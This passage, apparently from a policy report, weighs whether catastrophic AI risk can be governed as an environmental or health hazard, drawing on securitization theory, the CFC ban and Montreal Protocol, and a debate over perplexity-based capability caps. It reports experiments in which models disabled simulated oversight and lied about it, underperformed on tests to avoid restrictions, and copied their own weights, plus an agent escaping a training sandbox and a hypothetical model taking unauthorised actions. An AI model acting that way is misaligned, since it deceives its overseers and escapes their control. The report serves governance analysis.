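# Whether catastrophic AI risk can be governed as a public-health or environmental hazard

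## What it means to treat AI as a hazard or as a security threat

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few developers make them. Many scientists, some governments and several of these developers worry about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that such models could cause mass death, comparable lasting damage or human extinction. Such a catastrophe could result from misuse, accident or loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct or stop them.

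States have two broad traditions for dealing with danger. Civil regulators limit what factories emit, track epidemics, license medicines and recall faulty appliances. Defence ministries and intelligence services deal with enemies. Assigning AI to one tradition or the other settles in advance whether inspectors publish or classify what they find, whether a firm can appeal, and whether a foreign government counts as a partner or a suspect. The choice is not obvious. IAPS's *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* searched all US federal agencies for useful models, scoring them on criteria such as expertise, enforcement against powerful companies and attention to uncertain phenomena. Its candidates for further study included the Environmental Protection Agency and the financial regulators, but also regulatory branches of the Departments of Energy and Defense.

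### What a frame does

A frame is a way of describing a problem that implies who is at risk, what causes the harm, who should act and with which tools. The idea owes much to communication research. In *Framing*, first published in 1993, Entman (2015) says that people frame an issue by making some aspects of it more noticeable, which promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. For example, American reporters during the Cold War treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, atheist aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. The choice of remedy usually also implies which body is responsible, since someone must be in charge of the tools.

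Framing can have a large effect on policy. Entman cites surveys on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question concerned civil rights, and a majority supported compulsory testing when it concerned public health. He also stresses that framing can leave options out. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage presented two options, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and people who favoured it got little hearing. Similarly, people debating how to beat an adversary in AI could rarely consider a joint halt, and people debating defective AI products could rarely consider espionage.

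### The hazard frame and its four forms

In the hazard frame, a danger is an unintended by-product of an activity worth keeping in some form, and regulators should measure and reduce that danger. The table compares the frame's four forms with the security frame.

| Frame | Who is at risk | Cause of the harm | Who acts | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard: environmental | People and ecosystems outside the transaction | Emissions or waste whose cost the producer does not bear | Environmental agency | Limits, bans, impact assessments |
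| Hazard: public health | A population | A pathogen or exposure that spreads | Health authority, laboratories | Surveillance, duties to report, containment |
| Hazard: drug licensing | Patients | A product whose effects only careful trials reveal | Medicines regulator | Testing before sale, approval or refusal |
| Hazard: product safety | Users and bystanders | A defect in design, manufacture or warnings | Market inspectors, courts | Standards, recalls, liability |
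| Security | A state or people | Usually an adversary | Security agencies | Secrecy, export controls, compulsion, force |

An impact assessment is a required written study of an activity's likely effects. It is completed before a decision about the activity, but usually does not dictate that decision. Under approval regulation, best known from drug licensing, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

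The four forms differ most in where they put the burden of proof. A factory can generally run until an authority finds that it breaks a limit, whereas a drug company may not sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. They also differ in whether the people harmed chose to use the product. Patients take a medicine hoping to get better, while people downwind of a smelter are exposed to its pollution without choosing to be. Catastrophic AI risk resembles pollution in this respect, since most of those who would suffer have no say in what a developer does. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as medicines regulation does, is attractive because the developer knows its AI model best and is often the only party able to test it before release.

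The choice of agency also matters for reasons beyond its legal powers. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book on American regulators edited by James Q. Wilson, highlights the book's observation that officials work above all to avoid what their own agency considers a catastrophe. For officials at the Food and Drug Administration, that meant thalidomide babies rather than patients who might have died waiting for a drug still under review. The staff of an AI regulator would likewise bring an idea of catastrophe from the tradition they came from.

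### The security frame and securitization

In the security frame, a danger is a threat to the survival of a state or people, usually from an adversary, and security agencies should meet it with exceptional powers. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The concept comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Buzan and Wæver wrote with Jaap de Wilde in 1998, is its standard statement.

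Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out their definition. A securitizing actor, typically a minister or another influential person, declares that a referent object faces an existential threat. The referent object is whatever people see as threatened and as having a legitimate claim to survive. It is often a state, but it can also be an economy, a nation or an ecosystem. If an audience accepts the declaration, the actor gains a licence for emergency measures; otherwise the declaration is only a "securitizing move". Buzan and his co-authors call securitization "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

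The definition does not address how dangerous the thing is. Far more people die in traffic than in terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet only terrorism has brought mass surveillance and suspended civil rights. Successful securitization shows that the portrayal persuaded people, not whether it was accurate. The danger may be as lethal as claimed, but the founders were still wary of the process, partly because of the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, others cannot tell defence from offence and arm in turn, and all end up less safe. Some of their critics answer that certain dangers, including climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment.

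Between emergency powers and everyday regulation lies a good deal of middle ground. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a scheme that separates threat logic, risk logic and ordinary politics:

- Under threat logic, something is about to harm a valued object directly, and survival justifies secrecy and unconstrained action.
- Under risk logic, conditions exist that could lead to harm, and the response is precaution: safety margins, better governance, more resilience.
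- In ordinary politics the problem is one good or evil among others, which governments trade off against the rest.

A minister who warns that an enemy will steal a model is reasoning about a threat. An official who wants a margin between what a model can do and what its safeguards can contain is reasoning about risk, and one who weighs a month's delay against lost growth is doing ordinary politics. Treating AI as a hazard mostly involves risk reasoning and ordinary politics, while treating it as a security matter mostly involves threat reasoning.

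The match is loose, though. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article on global climate policy, takes as its central puzzle that apocalyptic language rarely leads to extraordinary measures and mostly ends in piecemeal risk management. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry about the opposite problem, that exceptional measures may spread much further than anyone first wanted if security agencies take on risks as well as threats. A threat implies a direct chain of harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make future harm possible, and those conditions are everywhere.

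The line between ordinary regulation and securitization is also hard to draw. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard a duty to report training runs and test results as normal politics, much like rules in aviation or pharmaceuticals. They think a regime in which government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. That second claim is open to doubt, because medicines regulators already register every new drug and keep unapproved ones off the market without a state of emergency.

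Macrosecuritization is securitization that aims to protect humanity as a whole rather than one state. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) brought the idea into a theory that had dealt mainly with states and similar groups. Such groups easily cast one another as threats, but a speaker for all humanity struggles to find an audience. An example for AI is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published in 2023. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside a public-health danger, pandemics, and a military one, nuclear war.

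Hobson and Corry are sceptical of appeals to humanity. They ask who gets to define humanity and choose the means of securing it, and fear that it will be a global security elite working within existing hierarchies. The late political scientist Nathan Sears argued that attempts at macrosecuritization fail when great powers fear one another more than they fear the common danger, according to his dissertation abstract in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*.

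### Does AI have victims yet?

People who doubt that the hazard frame suits catastrophic AI risk argue that the risk has no current victims, that its mechanisms are speculative, and that the benefits of taking it go to a few firms. Each claim could be false, or could be true without affecting whether the frame is suitable.

AI in general already has victims. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, documents fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. It also describes research suggesting that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking in vulnerable users, and some alleged cases of harm have reached the courts. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. Among several hundred million users, that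 is roughly a million people, though not all of them are worse off for it.

These people are not the victims of a catastrophe, however. A rule that protects lonely teenagers from chatbots by requiring age checks or crisis-line referrals does nothing about a model that a developer runs only internally. The two groups of victims are most alike in cases of misuse, because criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and a catastrophic attack would be a larger event of the same kind. There are no such smaller cases of loss of control outside laboratories.

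So the premise holds for the worst part of the risk, but it matters less than it seems to, because hazard regulators often act before anyone is hurt. A medicines agency that waited for victims would have failed at its job. Without victims, however, there are no death counts, which regulators usually use to estimate how large a danger is, and no bereaved families, who usually make legislators listen.

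### Are the mechanisms still speculative?

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control. A system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experiments have found partial evidence of the first two. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. Others scored worse than usual on capability tests when given information that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new server. A much simpler system shows more clearly how a system can come to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent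 ignored it and went to the old spot.

How much this proves is disputed. Some of the instructions practically invited misconduct, and the models mostly failed in basic ways or got caught. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in an assessment he chairs, used evidence published before December 2025 and judged that current systems could not yet bring about loss of control, largely because agents lost track of long tasks. That reassurance has weakened, because agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". It seems that researchers have observed several steps of the mechanism, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

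Some researchers think the full chain of events will never occur, either because AI systems will not acquire the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If systems never acquire those capabilities, there is little to regulate, but if safety depends on monitoring, someone has to build it, pay for it and check that it works.

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on the social effects of automated systems, makes a broader criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject putting extinction first. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, when it is one possible outcome that policy could promote or avoid. They also object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, because no present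 injustice can compete with the result. The probabilities in these calculations come from polling experts about something that has never happened, not from observed frequencies. Loi and colleagues also suspect that slower routes to disaster, in which rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against any grave threat, get less attention because they are harder to model.

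Much of this argument is convincing. The objection to made-up precision is a good one, but it applies to a negligible estimate of the risk as much as to a 10% estimate. The objection to inevitability tends to support regulation of frontier models, because if people choose whether and how to build these systems, governments can constrain that choice. Loi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that extinction talk suits companies because it never threatens their business. A rule that held back a finished model would cost its developer money within weeks. Their case also does little to challenge the laboratory results, since an evaluator can find a model disabling its oversight without relying on a theory about future generations.

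Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason for regulators to postpone protection against serious harm. The principle lowers the standard of proof for acting, but leaves open how much protection to require and how much to give up for it.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a state in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign defensible probabilities to them. A regulator in that state cannot multiply the damage by its probability and compare the result with the cost of a rule.

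Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench useless rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The evidence needed to justify regulation therefore depends on what the regulation does. When some links in the causal chain have been observed and others are conjecture, the evidence is a reasonable basis for duties to test, report and admit inspectors, which cost little and which a legislature can repeal. It is a weaker basis for a permanent ban, and weaker still for emergency powers, because governments do not always give them up.

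### Who gains, and why that makes rules hard to pass

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few firms can do it, and the income goes to them and their investors. But Bengio and colleagues counted almost a billion users of AI at the start of 2026, and the number has since passed a billion. Access is very uneven, from more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under a tenth in many poorer countries. Still, a benefit that reaches a billion people is not concentrated, so the premise that AI's benefits are concentrated is true only of the profits. Many older hazards also had widely shared benefits, such as coal plants that supplied electricity to whole cities while their owners took the profits.

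The profits matter because of who fights a rule. Wilson sorted regulatory politics by how a proposed policy spreads its costs and its benefits, each of which, as The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) recalls, can be either concentrated or diffuse. The benefits in question are those of the rule, so the profits of AI firms enter the scheme as possible costs. DeLong gives Wilson's names for the four combinations:

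| | Rule's benefits diffuse | Rule's benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule's costs diffuse** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **Rule's costs concentrated** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

A rule against catastrophic AI risk looks like what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. A developer facing months of delay knows what it stands to lose and can hire lobbyists. Each member of the public gains only a slightly smaller chance of a disaster that may never come, which is too little to organise around, and many of the beneficiaries live abroad or are not yet born. In Wilson's account such laws do pass, but they need an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who can turn scattered concern into pressure, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. Because catastrophic AI risk has no victims yet, campaigners have a reason to point to people harmed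 by chatbots instead, but the resulting law may address those harms without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

The classification may not hold. DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about what happens in the common situation where no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall, which describes AI rather well. If a licence kept small competitors out, the large developers would gain from it, and the politics would move towards the client type. If users came to believe that a rule would take away tools they rely on, its costs would look diffuse. The security frame may change the classification again, because it makes the defence establishment a concentrated and powerful beneficiary of the rule. That could make a law easier to pass and also change its purpose.

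### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses a new model internally to help build the model's successor. Tests show that the model sometimes takes unauthorised actions. A rival is months behind. Nobody has been hurt, but a failure would harm people in every country.

Every part of the example is plausible. Bengio and colleagues list AI research among the sensitive settings where developers may deploy AI systems, and warn that competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards such as tight permissions. The developer has made no sale and caused no measurable pollution, and there need not be an enemy involved. It could stop using the model until it understands the test results, restrict what the model can reach, or carry on and hope to stay ahead. A government that learned of the results would have to decide which of these to require, and which of its agencies had the authority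 to require it.

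## How CFCs were restricted before anyone was shown to be harmed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and industrial cleaning fluids. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so for about forty years they were considered among the chemical industry's safer products. Governments began to restrict them in the 1970s, when the evidence against them was a prediction that they would deplete ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had yet shown that they had injured people, damaged crops or even reduced ozone. This is one of the closest environmental precedents for restricting a potential cause of catastrophe before it is shown to have harmed anyone.

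### A prediction and a ban on spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the great virtue of CFCs, their stability, was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the molecules down, so over the years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

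ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The ozone loss would build up over decades, and CFCs already in the air would keep rising into the stratosphere long after factories stopped making them.

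*How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* reports that by December the two chemists wanted a ban on CFCs as spray propellants. Morris wrote it for an institute that promotes precaution, with advice from people involved in the events. The producers replied that the theory was speculative. DuPont, the largest of them, told Congress that no concrete evidence supported it, and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. This was a fair description of the science, since nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but waiting for proof was a much weaker policy. CFCs stay in the air for many decades, so proof of harm would have arrived long after the emissions that caused it.

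American consumers boycotted CFC sprays in 1975, before harm was proven, and manufacturers quickly brought out alternatives. Officials also rejected the burden of proof DuPont wanted. Russell Peterson, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality after 26 years as a DuPont chemist, said that chemicals "are not innocent until proven guilty". Alexander Schmidt, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, saw "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Morris dates the American ban to 1976, when the agencies announced it, but they issued the final rules in March 1978, with exemptions for a few essential uses such as some medical sprays.

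Between the announcement and the rules, Congress wrote into law the lower burden of proof that the industry had opposed. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to propose controls on anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if that effect may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. The agency could therefore rely on inference both for a gas's effect on ozone and for the resulting effect on people. A federal appeals court had already upheld limits on lead in petrol without proof of actual injury, and Congress chose the new phrase partly to endorse that reading of the law. Congress also told the agency to consider feasibility and cost. The spray-can ban rested on other statutes, mainly the toxic substances law, so the new standard mattered for the remaining uses of CFCs.

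### The stall and the ozone hole

The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries restricted CFCs in aerosol sprays, but for years almost nothing was done about other uses. The European Community cut aerosol use by about a third and froze its production capacity, which was well above what its factories were making. In 1980 the EPA considered limiting all other American uses, but the Reagan administration did not pursue the idea. Refrigeration, foam and solvents had no cheap replacement for CFCs, and the companies that depended on them organised against a limit. As chemists refined their models, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from around 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, which made the problem seem less alarming. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

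Some people used the time to prepare. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, got a plan of action adopted in 1977 and set up a committee to pool the research. Alan Miller, an environmental lawyer, told the Senate in 1981 that waiting ten years would be costly, and later drafted a petition that forced the EPA to return to the subject. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which acknowledged a potential harm but set no limits on CFCs.

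Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third. No model had predicted the size or location of the loss. Its cause was unclear, and some scientists favoured explanations that did not involve CFCs. Morris recounts that 18 scientists went to Antarctica in 1986 to investigate and said only that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role". About two dozen governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 on the basis of that tentative conclusion. Scientists settled the cause during the following year.

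| State of the evidence | What governments restricted |
|---|---|
| Theory alone, 1974 to early 1985 | Most spray cans in the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries; a loose capacity limit in Europe |
| Observed ozone loss, cause in dispute, 1985 to 1987 | All major uses: a treaty to freeze CFC consumption and then halve it by the end of the 1990s |
| Cause established, from 1988 | Complete phase-out, which the parties agreed in 1990, with money for poorer countries |

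The ozone hole's contribution to the treaty is debatable. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates left it out of their talks because nobody could explain it, and worked from the global models instead. American producers also accepted a treaty partly because they feared strict rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape. Still, the theory had been public for eleven years and had led only to inexpensive restrictions, which covered hairspray but not refrigerators.

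The Antarctic ozone hole had no known victims, but it was persuasive because it was a physical change that anyone with the right instrument could confirm. A comparable event for loss of control of AI might be a system that evades its developer for some weeks without hurting anyone. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But outsiders know of that escape mainly because OpenAI told them, whereas they could measure Antarctic ozone themselves.

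### How the Protocol caps a quantity

The Montreal Protocol limits a weighted total. Each substance has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone loss that a kilogram of it causes compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the commonest types. A government multiplies the tonnes of each substance by its potential and adds up the results:

weighted tonnes = Σ (tonnes of substance × its ozone-depleting potential)

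Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFC-12, with an ozone-depletion potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8. Its total is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 weighted tonnes. A 50% cut limits it to 70. The country could meet that limit by giving up 70 tonnes of CFC-12, or by giving up all of its CFC-113 (which saves 40) and 30 tonnes of CFC-12. Under the Montreal Protocol, the government chooses the mix, so users with cheap alternatives can switch first.

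The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit by importing what it stops producing. The parties also restrict trade with countries that have not joined. They review the science regularly and can tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Morris credits these rules with phasing out more than 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

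Two features of this calculation matter for AI. First, the damage is additive. A tonne of a given chemical does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and a country that exceeds its limit by a tenth adds only that tenth. Second, the weights count only damage to ozone, and producers under a cap will tend to move towards whatever it leaves out. Many moved to hydrofluorocarbons, which barely affect ozone and so escaped the original limits. Because hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, governments later had to bring them under the limits through the Kigali Amendment.

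### The conditions that helped

Molina and Rowland's mechanism could be tested one step at a time. If they were right, the stratosphere had to contain chlorine monoxide, and instruments on balloons found it within a few years. Researchers have likewise observed some steps towards loss of control in laboratory models, but these tests may become less reliable as models become more capable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects current auditing methods to degrade further and models to become more aware that they are being evaluated. Tests of the CFC mechanism did not have this problem, because CFCs react the same way whether or not anyone is observing them.

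The early bans cost little because other propellants, pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were already in the shops. For refrigeration, DuPont said in 1986 that it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and a firm that sells the replacement can survive a ban. An older or narrower AI model would also do for many everyday tasks, but developers compete to have the most capable model, and nothing can replace that. The benefits of frontier AI are also not negligible in Schmidt's sense. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists benefits that include scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks. Schmidt's reasoning could justify rules on particular uses of frontier AI, but hardly on the whole field.

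A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a small group of developers makes frontier models, at least for now. Falling training costs could end this similarity. Most of the Claude models that the developer Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. That is far less than outsiders had assumed. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps shrinking, more companies will be able to reach it, and regulators will find it harder to tell which ones have.

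CFCs were also measurable, which helped the treaty as much as any of these factors. Companies sell the gases by the tonne, and scientists can check reported production against measurements of the air. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than reported production allowed. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Frontier AI can't be checked this way, because a model inside a company leaves no comparable trace outside it and its capability has no natural unit.

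### Why stronger science did not produce stronger climate policy

Climate policy shows that good evidence does not always lead to restraint, though the ozone story could suggest that it does. Physicists understood the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide long before 1974. Scientists have since measured the warming and attributed it to human activity, and people have died in heatwaves that climate change made worse. Yet the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

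The design of the treaties does not explain the difference. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also capped a weighted total, converting each greenhouse gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide, much as in the example of the two CFCs. But it set no caps for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared the two protocols, put most weight on the costs and benefits of each to the United States. By official estimates, the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the country were more than a hundred times its costs, and the cuts were worthwhile even if no other country joined. Kyoto looked expensive and seemed to bring Americans little benefit.

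CFCs and carbon dioxide are unusually easy to compare because both warm the planet. Veerabhadran Ramanathan pointed out the warming effect of CFCs in 1975, and Morris cites modelling in which unchecked growth in ozone-depleting gases would eventually have warmed the climate as much as carbon dioxide. Governments removed this large source of warming, which came from a replaceable product made by a few companies, but struggled with carbon dioxide, which came from nearly every engine, furnace and power station.

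Frontier AI resembles the first case in its producers and, increasingly, the second in its users. Sunstein's comparison also raises the question of whether a country would gain by restraining its own developers if no other country did. It might gain a good deal from a rule that prevented an accident in a domestic laboratory. But if a foreign developer would run the same risk a few months later, the rule would only delay it by that long. Rivalry between states makes unilateral restraint much harder for AI than it was for spray cans.

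### What would a cap on AI count?

The obvious equivalent of a tonne of CFCs is the computation used to train a model, which is easy to count. But better methods can raise capability without more computation, as the low figures for Claude show. Pachocki proposed measuring perplexity instead in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If the probability were one half, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2. Developers measure perplexity after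 pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, rewards teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened this proposal, asking every frontier developer to accept limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman supported perplexity as the shared measure and said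 the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

As Constantin notes, the OpenAI proposal did not specify where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The Montreal Protocol had a base year, reporting duties and trade restrictions. The OpenAI proposal is closer to the Vienna Convention, a statement of purpose to which others could later add numerical limits. The SAFE AI Act's bounds on capability growth have a similar aim but work through licensing.

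A reply came on 4 December from Anthropic, whose chief science officer is Jared Kaplan. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence uses OpenAI's loss figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

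| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Outsiders cannot check the internal scores, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but there is other support for the general point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so a cap would restrict models more now than in 2024.

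Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of these models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading developers' private models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly once a cap gave developers a reason to put all their effort into later training.

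Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from legitimate training choices. Even honest figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. This problem, at least, seems solvable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a common test set, which would let regulators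 compare models on one scale, as ozone-depleting potentials did for gases.

The last drawback is that a cap could push developers toward a substitute with its own harms, as happened when hydrofluorocarbons replaced CFCs. If a cap covers only pretraining, developers will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more likely route to models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has said that it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

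These are good arguments against limiting perplexity alone, though Pachocki did not quite propose that. Kaplan would add three measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, gives related figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. All of these measures relate more directly to the danger than text prediction does, but nobody has weights for combining them into one number.

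Larsen and colleagues favour even the simple cap, as a first standard that developers could amend, much as governments amended the Montreal Protocol. Their larger worry is what they call overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they could not use, and capability could jump if a developer then broke the rule or a thief took the methods. CFC makers who obeyed their quotas built up no such reserve. The danger from AI models also does not add up the way tonnes of gas do. Ten models just below a threshold may be safe while one above it is not, so a single violation could defeat the purpose of the cap, and inspectors would need to catch nearly every violation.

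### Can precaution forbid everything?

Under any cap, developers give up real benefits because of a harm that may never happen. The best-known wording of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, applies to "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require regulators to act against any possible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

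Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the bolder versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including regulation itself. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. He thought people believe the principle gives an answer only because they notice the risks on one side. Applied to AI, these versions would forbid both training a more capable model, which might escape control, and stopping, which might delay a cure or weaken a country's defences.

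The usual reply limits the precautionary principle to catastrophic harms whose probabilities are unknown (Knightian uncertainty), and Sunstein accepts a version of it. In such cases, decision-makers should compare the worst realistic outcome of each option and avoid the worst of them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added the condition that they must care relatively little about the gains they would forgo. The ban on CFC spray cans easily meets these conditions. Its worst realistic outcome was slightly more expensive deodorant, while inaction risked lasting damage to the ozone layer.

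AI is a harder case than CFCs because restricting it could mean forgoing new medicines, which are worth far more than hairspray. Even so, the restricted principle supports a pause much more readily than a permanent ban. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026. The worst harm from such a pause is modest, whereas a permanent ban might deprive generations of patients of treatments. The principle stops being useful where both sides can name a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that losing the race to a hostile state would be as bad as losing control of a model has to estimate which is more likely, and the principle was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

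### Applying the CFC approach to the test case

The developer in the test case has a model that sometimes takes unauthorised actions while helping to build its successor. Under a standard like the one of 1977, a government could act before anyone was harmed, because harm from such a model may reasonably be anticipated. But it would need to know the test results. Other scientists could check Molina and Rowland's chemistry because it was published, but these results exist only inside the company. Before setting any limit, the government would have to require the company to report them or put auditors on the premises.

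If the ozone precedent is a guide, the government would manage to impose only the measures that cost the developer least. It could require the developer to narrow the new model's permissions, get human approval for changes to its successor's training, and use an older model wherever one would be adequate. Taking the new model off AI research altogether would be as hard as banning CFC refrigerants would have been in 1978, because the model's value lies in that work.

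A perplexity cap would do little here, because it limits only what the developer may pretrain next. The developer could still use the model it already has, and could build the successor by applying more reinforcement learning to the old base. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a more suitable rule, under which developers would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for AI research. For a model that has already misbehaved in tests, though, it would make more sense to end the wait when the developer can explain and prevent the unauthorised actions. The rival would have to wait too, because a developer that stops alone for several months may lose its entire lead, whereas the United States could ban its own spray cans and lose almost nothing to foreign producers.

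## Licensing frontier models like new drugs

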